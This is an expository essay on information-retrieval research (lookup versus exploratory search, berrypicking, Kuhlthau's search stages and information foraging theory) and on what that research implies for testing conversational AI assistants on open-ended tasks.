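# What exploratory search research implies for open-ended AI assistance

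## Background: lookup, exploratory search and the fixed-question test

Exploratory search is searching to learn about or investigate a subject when the target is unclear at the start and the work takes several rounds. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of finding documents in large collections, contrast it with lookup, in which the searcher has a precise target and can recognise at once that the search is done. Checking a museum's opening hours is a lookup, while planning a week in an unfamiliar city is usually exploratory, because travellers who read about the city start to want things they had not thought of.

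People who test search engines mostly leave that change out. They write down a question, collect the system's results and score them against the question as written. People who test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, mostly do the same. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, observe that most evaluations still put the whole task into a single message, while real users reveal and revise what they want as they go. Evaluators concentrated on single turns partly because earlier models such as GPT-2 could not handle a conversation of several turns, according to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025).

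Testing with a fixed question does little harm for lookup tasks. It is a problem for open-ended tasks, such as planning, writing or understanding a subject, which have no single correct result fixed in advance, because the person may end with a different question from the one the tester scored.

### The classic model and the test collection

The fixed question comes from what Broder, in *A taxonomy of web search*, calls the classic model of information retrieval. A person has an information need, which is something they want to find out, and turns it into a query. The system uses matching rules to compare the query with a collection of documents and returns the ones that match. If the results disappoint, the person can refine the query and search again.

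The model includes a loop, but each round changes only the query. Hearst (2009), in *Models of the Information Seeking Process*, points out that this assumes the need is static and that each round brings the query closer to it. She writes that observational studies contradict this assumption and support the berrypicking model, in which people gather information bit by bit while their question shifts. The difference is easy to miss because a reworded query and a changed need both show up as a new query. Someone who wants to know whether red wine protects the heart better than white might type "red wine heart" and then add "compared with white wine", which is a better wording of the same need. If they read a few articles and begin to wonder about exercise instead, their need has changed.

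Researchers turned the classic model into a test using the test collection. In *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, Sanderson (2010) lists its components: a set of documents, a set of topics (written statements of what somebody wants to know) and a set of judgments recording which documents are relevant to which topic. The researcher loads the documents into a system, submits the topics one by one and checks the results against the judgments, without a searcher taking part. According to Sanderson, the vast majority of published retrieval research measured effectiveness this way.

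The best-known early example is Cranfield II, which Cleverdon built in the 1960s from 1,400 titles and abstracts. He asked the researchers behind around 200 recent papers to write a question summarising the problem their paper addressed, and to rate the paper's references for relevance to it. His students then checked every document against every question, which produced complete judgments for 221 topics. But the people who wrote the questions had already finished their research, so any changes in what they needed to know had happened before Cleverdon asked.

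Two measures dominated from the start, and a textbook chapter, *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009), defines them as follows:

- Precision is the fraction of retrieved documents that are relevant.
- Recall is the fraction of relevant documents that the system retrieved.

Suppose a system returns 18 documents, of which 8 are relevant, and the collection holds 20 relevant documents in all. Precision is 8/18, about 44%, and recall is 8/20, or 40%. The two measures trade off against each other. A system that returned the entire collection would have perfect recall but very low precision. A document counts as relevant if it meets the user's need, not if it merely matches the words of the query, so a page about snakes is not relevant to a programmer who searches for "python".

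Both fractions depend on a count of relevant documents, and that count makes sense only for one particular need. Suppose the searcher in the example reads five of the eight relevant documents and realises that a different problem is more interesting. The scores stay at 44% and 40%, even though the other three documents may now be useless to the searcher and some of the ten "irrelevant" ones may be just what they want.

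This would not have surprised the people who ran such tests. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, a set of slides from the US standards institute NIST, Voorhees lists "user information need doesn't change" among the assumptions of the Cranfield tradition, and gives the objection that static judgments cannot reflect a changing need. She replies that the tests exist to compare systems. In her view, absolute scores mean little, but a system that beats another on the test collection should also beat it in use. She adds that many techniques developed in the laboratory later improved working systems. She also reports an experiment in which three independent sets of judgments for 48 topics differed but produced nearly the same ranking of systems.

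That experiment deals well with the worry that relevance is subjective, but not with the worry that needs change, because all three sets of judgments used the same written topics. The method's track record in working systems is better evidence, though it shows only that the method identifies better ways of matching documents to a stated need, which is narrower than helping someone who is still working out what to ask.

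### Needs that people cannot specify

An older, more fundamental objection comes from *ASK for Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, 1982), which argued that an information need arises from an "anomalous state of knowledge", in which a person recognises that what they know is inadequate for some problem but in general cannot specify precisely what would resolve it. Asking such a person for an exact request is unrealistic, since they came to the system because they lack the knowledge needed to make one.

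Belkin and colleagues argued against the "best-match" principle, on which the best response to a query is the document whose representation most closely resembles it. The principle assumes that people can say what they require, and that a statement of a need is the same sort of thing as a document that meets it. They thought both assumptions untenable. A document sets out, more or less coherently, what its author knows, while a query comes from someone who doesn't know, so there is little reason to expect the two to look alike. They proposed to interview people about the problem they faced and build the search from that description, without asking them to name the missing information. They judged that only two of the 35 people in their design study had needs for which best-match retrieval would be intuitively appropriate. Because the group was small and the classification was the researchers'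 own judgment, this is weak evidence of how common such needs are among searchers in general.

*Supporting Exploratory Search* (White, Kules and colleagues, 2006) gives a later example of the difficulty. Someone wants to find classical music they might enjoy, but doesn't know what Beethoven or Berlioz sounds like, or how Baroque differs from Romantic. According to the paper, such a person usually tries a tentative query, then looks through the results for cues about where to go next.

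People can be unable to specify a need that stays the same, and they can change a need they specify well. For example, a patient with a steady need may lack the medical word for it, and a historian may phrase every query exactly but still change direction after each book. Belkin and colleagues expected the inability and the change to occur together. They wrote that, as a consequence of their model, the anomaly and the person's view of the problem would probably change with each exchange between user and system, and concluded that systems should be highly interactive.

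### Lookup, learn and investigate

The usual distinction between lookup and exploratory search comes from Marchionini's *Exploratory Search* (2006). The paper sorts search into three activities and matches them to layers of need, from a single fact to expertise built over a lifetime.

Lookup returns discrete, well-structured things such as numbers, names, short statements or particular files. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know the chance of rain today. For lookup, a carefully specified query is enough, and there is little to compare afterwards.

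People search to learn when they want to understand how things are connected. For example, someone might want to know how bond prices relate to stock prices in order to manage a retirement portfolio. They search in several rounds and spend much of the time reading, comparing results and rewording queries to find out what the key concepts cover.

Investigating takes even longer, perhaps a very long time, and draws on substantial knowledge the searcher already has. An example is an experienced scholar looking for the most promising line of research, who may even hope to find nothing, because a gap in the literature is where new work can begin. Investigators therefore care more about recall than precision, but the web search engines of the time were tuned for precision on the first page.

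Marchionini groups learning and investigating as exploratory search, but he draws lookup, learning and investigating as overlapping clouds. For example, someone learning about bonds will stop to look up a definition, which leads them to relevant material to browse.

He concluded from this that lookup suits turn-taking, in which the person poses a query and the system returns results, while learning and investigating require strong human participation in a more continuous process. He had in mind interfaces with sliders and categories that redraw the results as the person moves the mouse. His own Relation Browser, a tool of this kind, did well in user studies against standard web retrieval, though it was less direct for simple lookups. Researchers still use the division of search into lookup, learning and investigating. *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning* (2025), which compares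 a search engine with a conversational system, takes it as the starting point.

### A kind of task or a way of searching?

"Exploratory" has had two meanings for almost as long as the field has used the word. The Noisy Channel, a blog about search, quotes a definition by White, Marchionini and Muresan that contains both. The word can describe a problem that is open-ended, persistent and many-sided, or a process that is opportunistic and iterative and mixes several tactics. The blog's author remarks that the first meaning covers a niche and the second covers almost everything people call search. White and colleagues also concede that "almost all searches are in some way exploratory".

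The blog defines a search as not exploratory if you know exactly what you want, know exactly how to ask for it, and expect either to get it or to learn that it is unavailable. If any of these conditions fails, the search is to some extent exploratory. Broder's example of a query for the newspaper *Haaretz*, which has in effect one right result, meets all three. But the test counts too many searches as exploratory. A person trying to identify a half-remembered song knows what they want and will recognise it immediately, but may still spend an hour finding words that lead to it. This search is a lookup, even though it is difficult, because its target is clear.

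In *Is Exploratory Search Different?*, Athukorala, Głowacka and colleagues (2016) tested the boundary between lookup and exploratory search experimentally. They gave 32 computer science researchers a search tool modelled on Google Scholar that covered papers from arXiv. Each participant did six tasks on machine learning, a field they knew only moderately, with up to 15 minutes for each. The researchers classified the tasks by how precise the goal was and how complex the path to it was. They called a task "core" if both criteria put it in the same category, lookup or exploratory, and "borderline" if they did not.

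| Task | What participants had to do (one of two versions) | Goal | Path | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | Learn as much as possible about reinforcement learning for a new project | Open | Complex | Core exploratory |
| Planning | Outline a talk on deep neural networks | Open | Complex | Core exploratory |
| Comparison | Collect literature for an essay comparing supervised and unsupervised learning | Open | Simple | Borderline exploratory |
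| Fact-finding | Give the definition of a technical term from the paper that introduced it | Precise | Simple | Core lookup |
| Navigation | Reach the paper that first presented a well-known method | Precise | Simple | Core lookup |
| Question answering | List three common sampling methods | Precise | Complex | Borderline lookup |

The clearest signs of exploratory search were the length of the first query, how far down the results people scrolled, and how long the task took. On the core exploratory tasks, people typed short first queries, such as "reinforcement learning", because they did not yet know what else to include. They also scrolled further and took longer. Eye-tracking showed no difference before the first click, although only 15 participants had usable recordings.

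Athukorala and colleagues then trained a classifier to distinguish the two categories using only behaviour during the first query, so it could not use completion time. It was right nearly 85% of the time on the four core tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy dropped to 60.3% when the two borderline tasks were included.

Participants' behaviour on those two tasks explains much of the drop. For the comparison, some participants read about each topic separately, as if learning, while others treated it as a lookup and typed something like "difference between supervised and unsupervised learning". The request for three sampling methods has a precise goal, but many participants began with the query "sampling methods" to learn about the subject, and 18 said they kept searching to verify answers they had already found. When the researchers relabelled question answering as exploratory, accuracy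 rose to 75.6%.

So the wording of a task doesn't determine how a person will search. The study's explanation is that people still explore when they have a clear question in an unfamiliar field. That is plausible, but all the participants had about the same modest familiarity with machine learning, so the study cannot show that an expert would have gone straight to the answer. The tasks were also assigned and had a time limit, so participants' goals were less free to change than they would be in their own work.

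It is sensible to use "open-ended task" for the task and "exploratory search" for what a person does. They often go together, but someone who asks what to read about the French Revolution and takes the first suggestion has an open-ended task and has barely explored. The person listing sampling methods explored a lot, though the task was not open-ended. Definitions in the literature still mix the two. *Characterising exploratory search tasks* (2025) attributes the difficulty of exploratory search to both the open-ended nature of the search and the ambiguity of the need. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026) stresses process, in which people follow promising directions and reword queries as they understand more. Information foraging theory, which compares searchers to animals looking for food, addresses when they should drop one direction for another.

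### What a conversational assistant changes

A conversational assistant is an AI system based on a language model that people use by exchanging messages, with or without web search. It returns composed text rather than a search engine's list of sources. Broder, writing about the web of 2001, could define an informational query as one whose target document already exists, but an assistant creates its reply in response to the query. Nobody can have judged that reply beforehand, so the stored judgments of a test collection do not cover it. Recall also has no denominator, because there is no finite set of good replies to count. Scroll depth, one of the better signs of exploration in the study by Athukorala and colleagues, has no obvious counterpart without a list to scroll.

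The assistant also keeps the earlier turns, so it can understand "somewhere cheaper" as the fourth message about a holiday, which a system that treats each query separately could not. Meng and Nie (2025), in *Conversational Search*, write that language models better understand conversational context and complex queries. This should help with the difficulty that Belkin and colleagues described, since people can start by explaining their problem and then react to the response. But the user and the assistant still take turns, a form of interaction that Marchionini thought suited to lookup. Someone waiting for a finished page of prose gets less feedback to guide their search than someone moving a slider across a set of results.

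## How the question changes during a search: berrypicking

The berrypicking model dates from a time when people still did most serious searching in libraries and on paper. In *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface*, Bates (1989) drew on studies of how researchers used printed sources and argued that online systems should support the same habits. She thought the field had learned a lot from using the classic model as a formal model for testing. But she wrote that it describes what people actually do in some searches, "but not all, perhaps not even the majority".

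Bates's model differs from the classic one in four ways. The query, by which Bates meant the person's conception of the problem as well as their search terms, keeps changing as the person reads instead of staying fixed. People find useful references and facts at every stage, rather than in one final set of results. They also change their search techniques as they go, and they move between sources, including books, journals, indexes and shelves.

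The name comes from picking blueberries, which grow scattered over the bushes, so that people have to pick them one at a time. Bates described six techniques in wide use:

- Footnote chasing: following the references in a useful article back to earlier work.
- Citation searching: finding later work that cites it.
- Journal run: going straight through the volumes of a central journal.
- Area scanning: browsing the shelves around a book already found.
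- Subject searching: using bibliographies and abstracting services, which list publications by subject.
- Author searching: checking whether the author of a useful work has written more on the topic.

Bates argued that berrypicking is more than a string of small classic searches, because only subject searching looks much like the classic model. Someone who follows a footnote, for example, never has to describe the subject, so there is no query to match against a document. She cited a survey in which over 87% of social science faculty said they got references from abstracting journals only occasionally, rarely or never.

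### Changing needs and small steps

The model combines evolving search, in which the need itself changes, with berrypicking in the strict sense, in which the person collects useful information bit by bit. Bates noted that people could pick berries without their need changing, although her article is about searches that involve both. For example, someone who collects quotes from five builders for the same wall has a fixed need. A need can also change without berrypicking, as when a person reads one report, drops the original question and finds everything they now want in a single book.

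Teevan, Alvarado and colleagues (2004), in *The Perfect Search Engine Is Not Enough*, give a reason to distinguish the two. They asked people to record their searches of email, files and the web, and found that most of these searches did not use keywords. People moved towards their target in small steps, guided by what they knew of the context, even when they knew exactly what they wanted. So a long trail of small steps, or a twenty-message conversation with an assistant, is poor evidence that a person's need changed.

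Bates's sharpest criticism was that the classic model assumed the user's need did not change during a search. In the 1960s Gerard Salton had developed iterative feedback, in which the system returns some documents, the user marks the good ones, and the system adjusts the query to find more like them. Bates thought this still belonged to the classic model, because the experimenters used feedback to improve the statement of a need they assumed stayed the same, whatever the user learned from the documents. If a participant changed the question after reading, she wrote, it would be "unfair", a violation of the design.

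This is because the system is scored against relevance judgments that stay tied to the original topic. A participant who marked documents for a new interest would lower the system's score even while getting what they wanted.

Some later work on feedback drops the assumption. *An Extended Relevance Model for Session Search* (2017) describes a method that uses each change of query as a clue to how the person's need has changed. It compares the words they keep or add with the contents of results they have already clicked, and estimates the current need from the overlap. This addresses much of Bates's complaint, though the method can detect little when a person types similar words with a new purpose.

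### Uncertainty first, focus later

Bates did not say when in a search the changes tend to come. Kuhlthau's *Inside the Search Process* (1991) proposed a typical order of stages for a large piece of research, along with the feelings typical of them. At initiation, people realise that they lack knowledge and often feel apprehensive. At selection, they choose a general topic and usually cheer up. During exploration, they read around the topic, find that sources seem to conflict, and often become more confused. At formulation, they settle on a focus, or personal angle on the topic, and their confidence rises. At collection, they gather material on that focus, and at presentation, they finish the search to write up or use what they found.

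Surprisingly, reading makes people less sure during the exploration stage. Rutgers' *Information Search Process*, a web page on the model, states as a general principle that information commonly increases uncertainty early in a search. A person may therefore be worse at stating a request after reading three good sources than before reading any. Kuhlthau concluded that the best-match principle, which Belkin and colleagues had criticized, works well only after formulation.

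She derived the six stages from the journals, search logs and interviews of 26 academically able high school seniors, each writing two research papers. Four more studies followed, including one of 147 seniors in six schools and another of 385 library users at 21 sites. In both of these, participants answered surveys at the start, middle and end of their search, and their thoughts became narrower and their confidence rose. Surveys at only three points cannot confirm the order of six stages, so the evidence for the detailed sequence comes mainly from the original 26 students. Hearst also cites a study by Vakkari, in which 11 students working on master's projects over four months went through the stages at varying speeds.

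Many people never reached the turning point. In Kuhlthau's largest study, only half made focused statements about their topic at the end. Most participants were students with an assigned paper, so some of the anxiety may have come from the assignment. About 50 public library users, who had brought their own problems, showed a similar pattern but started out more confident.

Kuhlthau and Bates also describe different kinds of change. Kuhlthau's student narrows a topic, for example from "the Civil War" to "railways in the Civil War", and their earlier questions still make sense. Bates's searcher can drop the earlier question and pursue a different one.

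### A worked example: the heat pump

Consider a householder who wants to install a heat pump this year and asks an assistant what one costs.

| Turn | What the householder asks | What prompted it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What a heat pump costs for a three-bedroom house | The plan to install one | Nothing yet |
| 2 | What it costs for a three-bedroom house with poor insulation | The first reply explained that heat loss affects the size of pump needed, and so the price | The wording |
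| 3 | Whether a grant would cover part of the price | The price was higher than expected | A sub-question |
| 4 | How to insulate the loft and walls, leaving the heat pump until later | The reply on grants mentioned help with insulation, and that a better-insulated house could use a smaller pump | The goal |

At turn 2 the householder has only described their house better and still needs the price of a heat pump for it. The turn 3 question about grants is new, but the answer still helps with the original plan. At turn 4 the plan has changed. We can distinguish this change from the earlier ones by asking whether the person would still want a perfect answer to their first message. They would after turn 3, but after turn 4 an exact price for a heat pump is of little use to them, at least for now.

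An observer can find it hard to tell a sub-question from a new goal. If the householder had asked about grants because they had started to wonder which home improvements the government would pay for, the same message would have marked a new goal.

A tester who scored the first reply against the first message would give full marks for a correct price range. The tester would give no credit for the remark about insulation, and might even count it as a digression, although it led to the rest of the conversation.

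### Does the argument hold?

The case for caring about such remarks runs as follows:

1. People's needs change while they search.
2. What the system returns causes part of that change.
3. So the worth of an answer includes where it leads the person next.

Bates wrote that there was "ample evidence" for evolving, berrypicking searches. She cited four reviews of research, most of it on academics, and a study by Ellis. In that study, *The derivation of a behavioural model for information retrieval system design* (1987), Ellis interviewed academic social scientists and sorted their habits into starting, chaining, browsing, differentiating, monitoring and extracting. *Modeling the Information-Seeking Behavior of Social Scientists* (2003) revisited his account through email interviews with 60 faculty members in 14 countries.

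This is good evidence that scholars use many techniques and sources, but weaker evidence that their needs change, since a person can follow footnotes or monitor a journal for years with the same question in mind. Scholars are also an unusual group, because finding new questions is part of their job. Bates acknowledged that the research was largely on academics, and only suggested that her model would fit many searches outside academia.

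More direct support comes from O'Day and Jeffries, who interviewed 15 business analysts about their typical searches. Hearst reports that results that served one goal tended to trigger new goals. The analysts changed direction when they found something interesting or unexpected, or something that exposed a gap in their knowledge. The group was small and described its own behaviour, but the analysts worked outside universities and the finding is about changing goals.

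This probably happens less often to experts. In *Revisiting Exploratory Search from the HCI Perspective*, Diriye, Wilson and colleagues give the example of choosing an internet telephone service. A novice has to learn about the technology before deciding, while someone who already knows it can just ask which services exist and which has the best quality. They offer this as a hypothesis without an experiment, but the general idea is hard to doubt, since a heating engineer would have mentioned insulation in the first message. The claim that questions change during a search is therefore safest for people working in a field they do not know well.

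#### Whether the system causes the change

*Where Do All These Search Terms Come From?* (Hienert and Lusky, 2018) used eye tracking to study where people get their search terms. Thirty-two students and postdoctoral researchers received a document on educational inequality and had ten minutes to find similar ones in a social science library. They had read about 78% of their search terms on the screen before typing them. The share was probably high because everyone started with a relevant document. In logs of 96,067 real sessions, the system had displayed only about 38% of the terms beforehand, although the logs did not capture everything on the screen.

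Counting the new query terms that appeared on pages a searcher had already visited overstates how much those pages influenced the query. Eickhoff, Dungs and Tran recorded ten students in 30 web search sessions for *An Eye-Tracking Study of Query Reformulation* (2015). Of the terms the students added to their queries, 43% had appeared on pages they had already visited, but the students had looked at only 21%.

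Both studies are about words, and the householder's second message shows that new words can express an old need. Someone may also read a word they already knew and would have typed anyway. The evidence about goals is more limited. In *Conversations over Clicks* (2025), the first author worked through a loosely defined task in 92 exchanges with a chatbot, and the replies were the main trigger for further information gathering. Seventeen queries explored the subject area before a plan took shape between exchanges 51 and 52, and only one did afterwards. That resembles Kuhlthau's move from exploration to focus, but it is one person studying their own behaviour. To show that replies cause new goals, researchers would have to give similar people different replies and find that their goals then differed.

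There is good evidence that search systems supply some of the words people use in later queries. It is plausible that they also change what people want, but this is much less well tested.

#### Whether that makes an answer worth more

If replies do change goals, an answer can help by resolving a question or by replacing it with a better one. Replacing it helps only if the better question is worth something to the person. For the householder it clearly is, if it saves them from buying a larger pump than they need. O'Day and Jeffries found that the main value of their analysts' searches lay in what they learned and collected along the way, more than in the final results.

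Not every diversion is valuable. Steering the householder towards an expensive renovation they didn't need would count against the reply. The assistant also doesn't deserve all the credit for a good outcome, because an installer might have brought up insulation on the first visit. The reply's value is the difference between where the person ends up with it and where they would have ended up without it, which nobody can determine from the reply alone. The argument is therefore a good reason to look beyond single answers, but it doesn't provide a formula for scoring them.

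### When the first answer is complete

Bates's searchers came across new ideas because they had to look for things. An assistant can write a finished answer immediately, so its users might come across far fewer new ideas.

Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026), in *Information Farming*, hypothesise that generative AI is moving people from gathering information to growing it. Their example is a researcher writing about the "laws" of information retrieval. A forager would query databases, follow citations and piece the findings together. A farmer asks an assistant for a list of the laws, then asks it to expand each entry, shorten the descriptions, correct the mathematics of one law and remove another that doesn't belong. The farmer's effort goes into shaping one text instead of moving between sources. Azzopardi and Roegiest expect people to combine the two approaches.

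If they are right, berrypicking in the strict sense suffers more than evolving search does. Most of the researcher's requests change the text but not the goal, though the goal can still change during farming. A researcher who finds an error in one law may well start to wonder whether the others are correct. Still, Azzopardi and Roegiest themselves warn that farming may reduce exploratory search and critical thinking.

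Two other 2026 papers suggest that AI shifts the searcher's work rather than removing it. According to *ConSearcher* (2026), direct answers shift the burden of filtering from browsing to wording the question, which is hard for someone whose need is still vague. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) concludes that the models of Bates and Kuhlthau fit students' use of AI with some modification: students hand over part of the synthesis and spend more effort on specifying, directing and checking. Handing over synthesis could matter a good deal if Kuhlthau is right that people form a focus by reconciling sources that seem to disagree, because a smooth summary may hide the disagreement.

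The effect of a complete first reply depends on what "complete" means. If the assistant had first given the price, explained the effect of insulation, listed the grants and compared the two orders of work, the householder might have changed their mind while reading and gone straight to the question about lofts and walls. The goal would have changed just as much, but in one step instead of three, and the transcript would show less of how it happened. A reply that gave only an exact price would also have been a complete answer to the question asked, but it would have given the householder nothing to prompt a change of goal.

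### What the models predict about assistants

If the models carry over, people with open-ended tasks should begin with vague requests, because they cannot yet say what they need. The earliest useful evidence on conversational form comes from *Investigating Conversational Search Behavior For Domain Exploration* by Schneider, Afzal and colleagues (2023). They paired 26 students in a text chat. In each pair, one student had a spreadsheet on nature parks, historical figures, time-travel fiction, food or football, and the other had 15 minutes to explore it by asking questions. The students then swapped roles, for a total of 26 sessions and 669 messages.

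Most sessions opened with a greeting and a general question about what the data covered. The students then asked about its dimensions, and only later about details such as counts and rankings. In their feedback, they asked for a short introduction at the start and criticised one-word answers.

That fits the prediction, but the study's set-up made the result likely. The students had no task beyond exploring, and they couldn't ask precise questions about a spreadsheet they had never seen. Both sides of the conversation were also human. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), which studied people using ChatGPT for informal learning, is evidence against the prediction. Its participants skipped the general overview and asked for specific, personally relevant information. One mentioned a personalised guide based on what the system had saved the day before.

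People may type a specific request before they have worked out what they want. Kuhlthau found that most people described their task as gathering or completing at nearly every stage, even when her model classed them as exploring. The householder's first message was specific too. A long prompt does not show that someone knows what they want either, because people write longer prompts than search queries whether or not they do. The prediction should instead be that opening messages leave out considerations that later turn out to matter. The ChatGPT study does not refute that version, though it does count against the simpler idea that people start broad.

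Later messages should also sometimes contradict earlier ones. This follows more from Bates than from Kuhlthau, because narrowing a topic, as Kuhlthau describes, only adds detail. Schneider and colleagues could not test this because their students had no goal to abandon. It matters for design because Tack and colleagues found that language models do substantially worse when what the user wants changes during a conversation.

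Under the berrypicking model, we would also expect useful material to be spread over many turns. The student chats did have many turns, averaging 25.7 messages, and about a third of all messages contained a request. But the messages averaged only 46 characters, and an assistant that writes a page at a time could give the same material in far fewer turns. People can also ask it to summarize everything at the end. The householder might ask for a summary after turn 4 and keep only that reply, although the earlier turns determined what went into it. A tester would have to look at what people use from each reply and what each reply leads them to ask.

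Finally, Bates's searchers changed both their techniques and their sources as their needs shifted, so people using an assistant will probably move between tools too. Azzopardi and Roegiest cite studies in which people brought material from search engines into an assistant. The householder might leave the chat to check a grant on a government website, then return with its conditions. Bates's model doesn't predict when a person will make such a move.

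## When people stay and when they leave: information foraging

Information foraging theory is meant to predict such moves from the time and effort they take and the benefits they bring. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed it at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center in the 1990s, borrowing mathematics that biologists used to model how animals look for food. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) gives the full version.

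The theory assumes that people adapt to gain as much valuable information as they can relative to the resources they use, mainly time and mental effort. They can change how they search or change their surroundings, for example by keeping the books they use most within reach. Pirolli and Card had already argued, in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (1995), that when information is plentiful, the main design problem is making good use of people's time, more than collecting further information. They treated the optimal strategy as what people would tend towards if nothing else got in the way. They did not assume that people calculate it, and they recognized that people often settle for something good enough.

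The theory has three parts:

- Scent: how people use cues such as titles and snippets to guess the value of a source before opening it.
- Patches: how long people stay in a place where information is clustered, such as a website or a result list, before they move on.
- Diet: which kinds of source people bother with at all.

The householder who wanted a heat pump is following a scent when they pick a link because its title mentions grants. Patch models deal with how long they read the grants website, and diet models deal with whether they ever read homeowners' forums.

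### The patch rule

Suppose that a patch gives a person an amount of useful information g(t) in the first t seconds, and that reaching the next patch takes τ seconds. Someone who visits many such patches gains, on average,

g(t) / (t + τ)

per second. The gain usually slows down during a stay, because people take the best items first and the later ones repeat more and more of what they have already read. As *A random walk on Area Restricted Search* (2020) explains, people whose stays are too short spend too much of their time between patches, while people whose stays are too long waste it on a patch with little left.

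To find the best stay, differentiate the average with respect to t and set the result to zero. This gives

g′(t) = g(t) / (t + τ).

The left side is the marginal gain, the rate at which the patch is yielding information at that moment. The right side is the average rate over the whole cycle of travelling and reading. So the person should leave when the marginal gain has fallen to the average. Biologists call this the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976. His version also covers environments with many kinds of patch. The average then covers all of them, and the person should leave every patch at the same marginal rate, however rich it was at first.

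A simple curve with diminishing returns is g(t) = k√t, where k is the richness of the patch. On this curve, it takes four times as long to gain twice as much. The marginal gain is k/(2√t), so the rule becomes

k / (2√t) = k√t / (t + τ),

which simplifies to t = τ. The best stay equals the travel time. If it takes 60 seconds to get to another source, people should stay 60 seconds in each. If a better tool cuts the travel time to 5 seconds, they should stay only 5. They gain less from each visit, but they can fit in twelve visits where they used to make one, and their overall rate of gain rises about three and a half times.

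If the travel time is still 60 seconds but one rare patch has twice the usual k, the average rate stays at about k/(2√60) because the patch is rare. The marginal gain in the rich patch is k/√t, which falls to that rate at t = 240 seconds, so the best stay there is four minutes. In general, the best stay in a rare patch that is m times as rich as the others is m² times as long.

| Situation | Travel time | Best stay |
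|---|---|---|
| All patches ordinary | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Switching becomes cheaper | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| One rare patch is twice as rich | 60 seconds | 240 seconds there, 60 elsewhere |
| Cheaper switching and one rare rich patch | 5 seconds | 20 seconds there, 5 elsewhere |
| Every patch is twice as rich | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |

In the last row, the best stay doesn't change because doubling the richness of every patch also doubles the average, and the two changes cancel out. This holds when every point on the gain curve doubles in height. If people instead reach the flat part of the curve sooner, the best stay gets shorter. Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, reproduces a diagram by Pirolli and Card that shows this second case, where improving the patches makes the curve steeper. Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond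 to habitat changes*, observe that biologists had relied heavily on graphical arguments for such predictions, and work out the effects mathematically instead.

### Shorter stays or longer ones?

If a conversational assistant makes switching easier, for example by finding the right page and linking straight to it, stays should get shorter. But if the conversation is itself the richer patch, people should stay in it longer. A finding that people spend more time in a chat than they used to spend on a website therefore does little to confirm the theory, which could also have explained the opposite finding.

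Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by measuring how long people stay on ordinary websites. If switching has become easier, those stays should be shorter, along with all others. If the assistant is a rare rich patch, only stays with the assistant should be longer. This comparison works best with people who use an assistant occasionally. Using it for everything raises a person's average rate of information gain, so they will leave ordinary websites sooner even if switching is no easier.

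Another clue is how much people are still gaining when they leave. When switching is faster, they should leave while a source is still fairly productive. In the worked example, the marginal gain when people leave is about three and a half times as high with 5 seconds of travel as with 60. If a patch is richer than usual, but such patches are rare and travel time is unchanged, people leave it at the same low marginal gain as before, only later. A judge could therefore score how much each person gained from the last reply or two before leaving.

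The most direct test would be an experiment that changes one thing at a time. Links out of the chat could open slowly for some participants and instantly for others, with identical replies for both groups. A separate comparison could vary only the replies. If both change at once, the effects can hide each other. For example, if travel time falls from 60 seconds to 5 and the assistant is about three and a half times as rich as other sources, the best length of stay in the chat is still 60 seconds, so it would look as though nothing had changed.

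Researchers also have to choose what counts as a patch. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), which studied how blind people look for technical help, treats threads in accessibility forums and the responses of generative AI tools as patches. If each response is a patch, a chat of twenty messages contains twenty short stays with very little travel between them, rather than one long stay in a single conversation. Bryant notes the same difficulty on the web, where a patch can be a page, a site or a portal, depending on the level of analysis. Treating the whole conversation as the patch is better for studying whether someone leaves it for another source. But researchers have to decide this before they see the data, since otherwise they can choose the unit that makes their prediction correct.

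The rule for when people leave one source for another also applies to when they stop searching altogether, if the alternatives include everything else they could do with their time. Readers often get most of the value of a composed answer in the first minute. Its gain curve climbs steeply and then flattens, so the theory predicts that people will stop early.

Stopping early is efficient if the person has what they need, but people can only respond to the gain they notice. A householder who got only an exact price for a heat pump would see little more to gain and stop, without knowing that insulation mattered.

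### Hidden cues and a narrower diet

On a results page, people choose between sources by looking at titles, snippets, web addresses and dates. An assistant that writes an answer from several sources has already made that choice, and the answer gives few signs of how good each source was. The assistant may also follow information scent in its own searches. *Scent of Knowledge* (2025) describes a language model trained to search on foraging principles and estimate which lines of search are promising, but the person using it sees only the result.

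That person still has to decide how far to trust the answer, and will probably use whatever cues remain, such as fluent writing and the presence of citations. Both are weaker evidence than they look. Writing a clear page on heat loss used to require some knowledge of the subject, but a language model writes clearly whether or not it is right. A citation shows that the assistant has attached a source to a sentence, but someone has to read the source to find out whether it supports the sentence. Foraging theory predicts that people will judge value from cues that are easy to read, but not that they will rely on these two in particular. Researchers could test this by giving people the same correct and incorrect answers in polished and clumsy prose, with and without citations, and recording which ones they accept.

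The ChatGPT users in *Learning by Chatting?* judged what they read almost entirely by whether it was relevant to them personally. That helps people tell whether an answer fits their question, but it is a poor guide to whether the answer is true. One would expect people to rely on personal relevance if they had lost the usual cues about sources, so this is some indirect evidence that they had. The chat format may also have encouraged it, since one user said it felt like "getting a nutritional coach for free", and people tend to ask a coach about themselves.

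Generative AI can also add cues. *VideoTrail* (2026) uses it to show a video's structure and other cues that help people find particular moments, including ones they have seen before. Older sources were not always easy to judge, either. The accessibility forums in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* had vague link labels, inconsistent terminology and quoted text mixed in with replies, which made it hard for blind users to tell where the useful information was. For them, a clear AI reply in one place may be a considerable improvement, even if it hides its sources.

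The diet model predicts which kinds of sources people will drop. The profitability of each kind is the value a person expects from it divided by the time it takes to deal with. The best diet starts with the most profitable kind and adds the next most profitable, and so on, as long as each new kind's profitability is at least the value per minute the person would get from the better kinds alone, counting the time spent looking for them.

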